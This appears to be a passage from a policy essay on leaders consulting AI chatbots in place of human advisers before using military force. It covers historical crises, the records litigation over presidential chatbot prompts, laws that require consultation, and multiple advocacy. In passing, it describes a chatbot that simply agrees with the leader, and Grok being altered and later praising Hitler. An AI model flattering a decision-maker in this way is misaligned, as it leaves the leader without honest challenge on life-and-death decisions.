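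The debate lasted as long as it did because the group was small. Kennedy's advisers met in secret and misled reporters. If the news had broken on 17 October, Congress and the press would have demanded immediate action, and the Soviets would have had warning of the American response. Each extra adviser might have raised new objections, but might also have leaked the news and left the others less time to reconsider.

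The Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962, partly because the United States offered to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey if the Soviets kept the arrangement secret. Most of Kennedy's advisory group didn't know about the offer. Only nine American officials knew of it, according to National Security Archive research reposted by Portside. One was George Ball, who would later argue against the Vietnam War. The air force officers who dismantled the missiles the following April didn't know they were carrying out a bargain with Moscow (National Security Archive, 2023).

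Most of the wider group had argued against an open trade because Turkey and the other allies would feel sold out. Kennedy might not have won the group's agreement if he had needed it, and the chiefs were still preparing to invade. He also had reason to hide the deal from the public. After the crisis, an unnamed official told two journalists that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted a Munich" because he favoured trading bases. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* describes this as a smear. An official who read the journalists' article would have learned that proposing a concession can be as risky as opposing a war.

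Nikita Khrushchev kept his circle small too. He agreed to withdraw the missiles without consulting Fidel Castro, who was furious and would surely have tried to stop him. Castro then obstructed the deal by refusing to let inspectors into Cuba, so the Americans had to check the withdrawal from the air while Cuba threatened to shoot down their planes.

### How consultation can bring war closer

In Cuba and in 2019, the strongest pressure for an attack came from people whose job was to advise the president. The studies of hawkish advisers and American meeting records found that advisers' views matter a good deal. Outsiders push both for and against attacks, as they did when Trump consulted foreign leaders who had a great deal at stake in Iran. When Benjamin Netanyahu arrived at the White House on 11 February 2026, he had been pressing Trump for months to join a major assault on Iran, according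 to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). In May, Gulf leaders who feared Iranian attacks on their oil facilities helped persuade Trump to hold off on new strikes, Axios reported.

Procedures can also push a state toward war. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II, hoping that Britain might keep France out of the war, told the chief of his general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and the planned attack in the west went ahead. Here procedure stood in the way of a smaller war. On a lesser scale, American forces kept mobilising in 1962 after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw. Strategic Air Command's bombers and missiles reached their peak readiness on 4 November, a week after the deal.

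Preparations also create expectations. Once a president has warned allies and the embassy has sent families home, doing nothing makes him look as if he has lost his nerve. The more people a leader has to consult and warn, the more of them will notice if he backs down.

Secret talks between a few people avoid much of this, and leaders have often used them to get out of conflicts. A chatbot might help a president who wants to explore a concession without showing it to hawkish officials, since the president could work out the terms with it first. But there may then be nobody to catch a term that the other side will never accept or that the leader's own army won't carry out.

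### Which leaders a bypass would make more dangerous

This suggests that the effect of bypassing advisers depends on the leader's initial view. The earlier calculation covered only a leader who wants to attack. Suppose each adviser has a 10 per cent chance of making an argument that reverses the leader's view, whether for or against attacking, and that the leader changes course at most once.

| People consulted | Chance of an attack if the leader starts in favour | Chance of an attack if the leader starts against |
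|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Three | 73% | 27% |
| Ten | 35% | 65% |

Cutting the circle from ten people to three doubles the risk of an attack if the leader starts in favour of one, but lowers it by more than half if the leader starts against. Hawkish advisers make an attack more likely in both cases. If each has a 5 per cent chance of talking the leader out of an attack and a 15 per cent chance of talking the leader into one, ten of them leave the first leader with a 60 per cent chance of attacking and the second with an 80 per cent chance.

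The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic. Talking a reluctant leader into a war is usually harder than finding fault with a plan for one, and in most weeks no adviser is proposing an attack. But leaders have faced the situations in that column, as Kennedy did after he turned against bombing.

Where an AI fits in the table depends on how it behaves. One that agrees with the leader leaves them in the top row, alone with their original view. One that argues back might count as an extra adviser, perhaps a good one. Ten answers from the same AI don't amount to ten advisers, because they come from the same training and mostly share the same mistakes.

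Leaders who want to attack are also the most likely to bypass human advisers, which makes bypasses more dangerous on average than the table suggests. But the most determined leaders wouldn't have listened anyway. Trump received the main warnings before the war with Iran and overrode them, and consulting more people might have made no difference. A bypass does the most damage when a leader leans toward force but could still be talked out of it, like Kennedy on 16 October 1962 and apparently Trump on the afternoon of 20 June 2019.

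Nobody can reliably predict whether advisers will restrain a leader or push him toward escalation, and this can change for the same leader. In 2019 Trump had doubts about fighting Iran while most of his advisers wanted to strike, so consulting a chatbot instead of them might have made a strike less likely. By February 2026 several of his advisers had doubts, and he had largely made up his mind to strike.

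## Rules that could keep people in the consultation

No law requires an American president to consult advisers before using force. The constitution's drafters considered creating an advisory council but dropped the idea. George Mason of Virginia refused to sign the document, partly for that reason, and predicted that presidents would be "directed by minions and favorites". The constitution lets a president demand written opinions from the heads of departments but doesn't require it. Some other countries have stricter rules. In Washington, the dispute over leaders and chatbots has so far been mostly about records.

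### Keeping the prompts

On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to President Trump about his reported session with Grok. They told him that the United States owned any prompt he or his White House advisers gave a chatbot in the course of official duties, along with the answer, and that he had to preserve both (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026).

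They based this on the Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after the Watergate scandal. The act covers material that the president, close staff and White House advisers create or receive in connection with their official duties, but not purely private material. A president creates a prompt and receives an answer, so the congressmen's reading seems right for a question about capturing a foreign leader. Trump's questions about his own legacy are harder to classify.

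Raskin and Garcia raised three concerns. The first was that Trump had consulted an error-prone and easily manipulated technology instead of Congress. They cited the American strike that killed at least 123 children at an Iranian school and the false report about a Chinese ship, though The Korea Times pointed out that neither episode has been shown to involve Grok. The second concern was security. Prosecutors had charged an American soldier with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal, and Trump had discussed the same operation with a chatbot whose owner has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies.

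Their third reason was that a chatbot's owner can change its answers. In 2025 Musk had Grok altered so that it would stop giving "politically correct" responses, and that July it praised Hitler. If a foreign minister's opinions changed that sharply, the rest of the cabinet would notice. A president who talks to a chatbot alone might not notice a subtler change, but a saved transcript would at least let someone find it later.

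The congressmen asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on the White House's rules for keeping AI records, its contracts with AI companies, who could see the data, and any past incidents (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). An official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. That promise is narrow, because the Justice Department had concluded in April that the Records Act was unconstitutional.

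No public account of a briefing had appeared by early December. Raskin and Garcia were in the minority when they wrote, so they could request a briefing but not compel one. Cortellessa noted that a Democratic victory in the November midterms would put them in line to chair their committees. House committee chairs can issue subpoenas, but a subpoena can't produce a conversation that nobody saved.

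### What a president can keep off the record

The day after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House told its staff to keep saving most of their records but gave no instructions about the president's own. Historians and watchdog groups sued. On 20 May 2026 Judge John Bates held that the Act was probably constitutional and ordered the White House staff to comply with it. The *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) also records that the government's lawyers conceded that material a president creates on a personal device would typically have historical value, but White House systems would not save it automatically.

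The order binds the National Security Council, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026). It does not bind Trump, because courts generally can't issue injunctions against a president over official duties. An aide who receives a chatbot's answer from Trump has to keep it. But if Trump only reads the answer on his own phone, or a visitor types the question on theirs, no one covered by the order has anything to keep.

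A 2014 amendment requires officials who use an unofficial messaging account for government business to copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. But it defines electronic messages as communication between individuals, which excludes conversations with a chatbot. Congress could include them by adding a sentence to the law.

The government appealed, claiming that papers created in the White House belong to Trump, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the judges looked for a limit to that claim at the hearing on 16 October. They had announced no ruling by early December, and the case may go to the Supreme Court.

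Even full compliance would reveal little in time to affect a decision. A president controls the records while in office. The public generally has to wait another five years after that, and a president can restrict national defence material for up to twelve. Historians might then be able to compare a president's prompts with the diary and see when the president bypassed an adviser, which nobody can do now, but a general who wasn't called would find out too late to object.

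Some leaders might still hold back from asking a chatbot to justify a war if they expected historians to read the request. Others would use a channel that leaves no record. The government argued in court that disclosure makes advisers less candid, and Bates replied that the long delay before release protects them. Leaders could similarly object that disclosure would discourage them from asking foolish questions. That objection has some merit, since a president should be able to ask a chatbot which side of the strait Iran is on without embarrassment.

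Rules for departments are looser. The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI exchanges they rely on to make decisions or conduct official business, but Wilkinson notes that each agency decides when that applies. In Britain, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history while he was still a minister, much sooner than the American system would allow for a president. Such requests depend on someone outside government thinking to ask, and the law has exemptions for defence and national security.

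### Laws that require consultation

The National Security Act of 1947 set up the National Security Council but does not require the president to call a meeting or follow the council's advice. Harry Truman, who signed the act, attended only 12 of the 57 meetings held before the Korean War, partly because he did not want the council to appear to make his decisions.

Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, when the chairman of the joint chiefs advises the president, he must also present any dissent that another member has submitted. The duty applies only when the chairman gives advice, so it wouldn't apply if a president asked a chatbot about a blockade and never asked the chairman.

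American law on covert action is stricter. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before it starts. During the Iran-Contra affair, Ronald Reagan signed a finding meant to authorize an arms shipment that had already happened, and Congress banned retroactive findings in 1991. A similar rule for military force could require a president to certify in writing that the secretary of state, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a government lawyer had given advice before the order. A president could collect the signatures in ten minutes, but three more people would know about the order before it was given. Presidents would probably argue that the rule interfered with their power as commander-in-chief, and they could avoid it by calling the operation something else. Covert-action law already excludes traditional military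 activities.

War-powers laws mostly concern legislatures. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires American presidents to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. In April 1986 Reagan briefed congressional leaders on the bombing of Libya when the aircraft were already on their way. Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, but under a 2005 law it can only accept or reject the government's proposal, not amend it. Parliamentary approval is a real check on going to war, but the rules barely address whom the government talks to while writing the proposal.

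Some constitutions regulate the leader's own circle. Israel's Basic Law requires the government or a committee of ministers to make any decision to go to war. In April 2018 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, allowed the prime minister and defence minister to decide alone in extreme circumstances, but it removed that power a few months later. A chatbot cannot take the ministers' place under this law, although ministers who arrive to find a decision already prepared can still approve it without scrutiny.

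South Korea's constitution requires the president to put declarations of war, important military matters and martial law before the cabinet for deliberation. Yoon Suk Yeol met ministers for only a few minutes before he declared martial law in 2024, and the Constitutional Court gave the inadequacy of that meeting as one of several reasons for removing him. Judges can tell a real consultation from a token one, at least in a glaring case, but their decision came four months after the declaration. Parliament had voted to end martial law within hours, but it could not have reversed a missile launch.

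British rules are weaker because they depend on the prime minister. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers must give due weight to officials' advice and consult the government's law officers in good time before critical decisions. The code has long required anyone who summarises the law officers' advice for cabinet to attach the full text. When the cabinet received Lord Goldsmith's short statement on Iraq without his long opinion, the government argued that the statement was not a summary of that opinion. A leader who showed ministers only the last of six chatbot answers could similarly argue that it was not a summary of the other five.

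### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a similar principle into the defence law it passed the next month, which refers to human action in carrying out a president's decision. A president who consulted a chatbot before ordering a launch would still comply with both.

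In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had already gone further, committing to keep humans involved in all actions critical to *informing* decisions on nuclear use as well as executing them. An AI warning system that reported an attack straight to a president, with no officer like Stanislav Petrov in between, would seem to break that commitment. It is less clear whether a president's private chat with an AI about how Russia would respond to a strike would break it, since the president typing the question is human. American law gives the president sole authority to order a nuclear launch, so none of these commitments guarantees that a second person takes part in the thinking.

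Rules on governments' use of AI don't fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Canada's directive on automated decisions covers systems that help officials decide individual cases, such as visa applications. Britain's AI guidance is for civil servants. Ulf Kristersson's office said he kept security-sensitive information out of chatbots, which is sensible but does not affect whom a prime minister talks to.

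### Letting advisers see the exchange

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, was asked about President Lee's Gemini post in October 2026. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), she argued that people with more power have more need to be "immersed in a network that holds that power to account". She saw no simple way to monitor whether a leader uses AI well. In her view, a leader who uses AI for a sensitive decision has to follow both the rules for good use of generative AI and the rules for sensitive decisions.

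On that view, a government that already consults properly needs only modest rules for AI, while one that doesn't will gain little from an AI policy. This fits the history of narrow advisory circles, which formed without chatbots. Bryson herself says where a piece of knowledge came from so that others can check it, and she recently showed a slide with both an AI image and the prompt that produced it. On hard questions she asks several independent models, preferably from different countries, just as she asks several people from different academic backgrounds.

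Consulting several models may reveal a slant in one of them, but no model can hold a president to account. Showing the president's prompts to advisers could do more. Suppose a president's question to an AI about a strike went automatically to the national security adviser, the chairman of the joint chiefs and the White House counsel, along with every answer, not only the last. The chairman would learn that the president was interested in the Caribbean. The counsel could see that the president had asked how to justify a strike, not whether one was lawful. In the office experiment on asking colleagues for help, people were also somewhat more willing to ask when those colleagues could see their AI exchanges.

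This rule would reduce leaders' privacy. Leaders who know that three officials will read their questions may ask fewer of them or ask them on a private phone, and any of the three could leak them. Kennedy might not have wanted the joint chiefs to read a draft of his offer to remove missiles from Turkey. A government could apply the rule to questions about using force and exempt those about concessions, but many questions concern both. The government would also have to give the leader a secure system good enough that they would have little reason to use a commercial chatbot.

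A government that runs its own system could also have it return names along with answers. A prime minister who asked how a neighbouring country would react to a blockade would get a forecast, the date of the last intelligence assessment and the phone number of the analyst who wrote it. Making the analyst easier to reach might help even if the prime minister often didn't call.

### Multiple advocacy

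Someone can also use AI in a meeting to argue against the plan, where ministers can take up its points and the leader can't end the exchange unnoticed. But people discount a critic who is only playing a part. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups came up with more and better solutions when one member truly disagreed than when a member was told to act as devil's advocate. Ministers would likewise know that the AI had argued against the strike because someone told it to.

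Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, proposed a more demanding arrangement, which he called multiple advocacy, in the *American Political Science Review* in 1972. Officials who really hold different views argue them in front of the president, who acts as a judge, while a neutral manager keeps the contest fair. George set three conditions. The advocates need roughly equal resources, including information, analytical staff, standing with the president and skill in debate. The president or someone at that level has to oversee the process. There also has to be enough time for argument.

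The manager, usually the national security adviser, strengthens weak advocates, brings in new people to argue for options nobody is defending, and arranges independent checks on doubtful claims. George thought that managers who also pushed their own policies, spoke for the administration in public, or ran operations would find it hard to stay neutral. Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, has such conflicting duties because he also runs the State Department.

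Something like the contest George wanted took place in 1954, when French troops were under siege at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the joint chiefs, favoured an American air strike. The army's chief of staff, General Matthew Ridgway, thought that ground troops would have to follow, and he sent a team to find out what that would take. The team returned a grim report on ports, roads and disease. Eisenhower did not intervene. Ridgway later gave the report much of the credit for that decision, although Eisenhower also lacked support from Congress and the British. An AI could have written much of the report, but Radford would have found it easier to dismiss if the head of the army had not backed it.

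AI could help meet two of George's conditions. A foreign ministry with a small staff could use it to check a defence ministry's figures overnight, which would narrow the gap in analytical resources. Faster drafting would also leave more time for argument. Departments would have to use different models, or at least work separately, to avoid making the same mistakes. AI can't give a weak advocate standing with the president, and it would be a poor manager of the debate, since a manager sometimes has to tell a president that the meeting isn't over.

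I. M. Destler, a specialist on foreign policy organisation, replied to George in the same issue, describing the limits and drawbacks of the idea. It takes up a president's scarce time. A well-run debate can also make a bad policy look thoroughly tested. And since hawks seem to win more than their share of arguments, a fair debate might not lead to restraint.

### Leaders who do not want advice

One objection to all these arrangements is that nobody can make a leader listen. Richard Nixon had an elaborate system for circulating option papers, but he did not tell his secretary of state about Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing in 1971 until Kissinger was already abroad. The cuts to the National Security Council staff left its formal structure in place. A rule requiring Trump to hear the warnings about Iran twice would probably have made no difference.

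The objection is right about determined leaders and about what goes on in a leader's head, but consultation affects more than the leader's thinking. Officials who know about a plan can prepare evacuation flights, question its legality or refuse to take part, whether or not the leader cares what they think. They can also make a war politically damaging for the leader, as Saunders argues. A rule that they must be told about the plan early lets them do these things before the leader gives the order.

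Rules matter more for leaders who stop consulting people out of convenience, perhaps without noticing. If the cabinet secretary puts the foreign ministry on every agenda, the prime minister gets its view without having to remember to ask. The prime minister would have to cancel the item deliberately, and other people would see that. The routine would also put the ministry's view before a leader who leans toward war but could still be talked out of it.

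Routines of this kind are easiest to set up before a crisis, when no one knows which side they will favour. They are also easy to abolish. An American president acting alone can rewrite the memorandum on the National Security Council's procedures, and a British prime minister can do the same with the Ministerial Code. A statute lasts longer, but a legislature usually has to pass it over the objections of the leader it would bind. If Congress required a written finding before the use of military force, as it does for covert action, a president who ignored the rule would need officials willing to carry out an order they knew lacked one.
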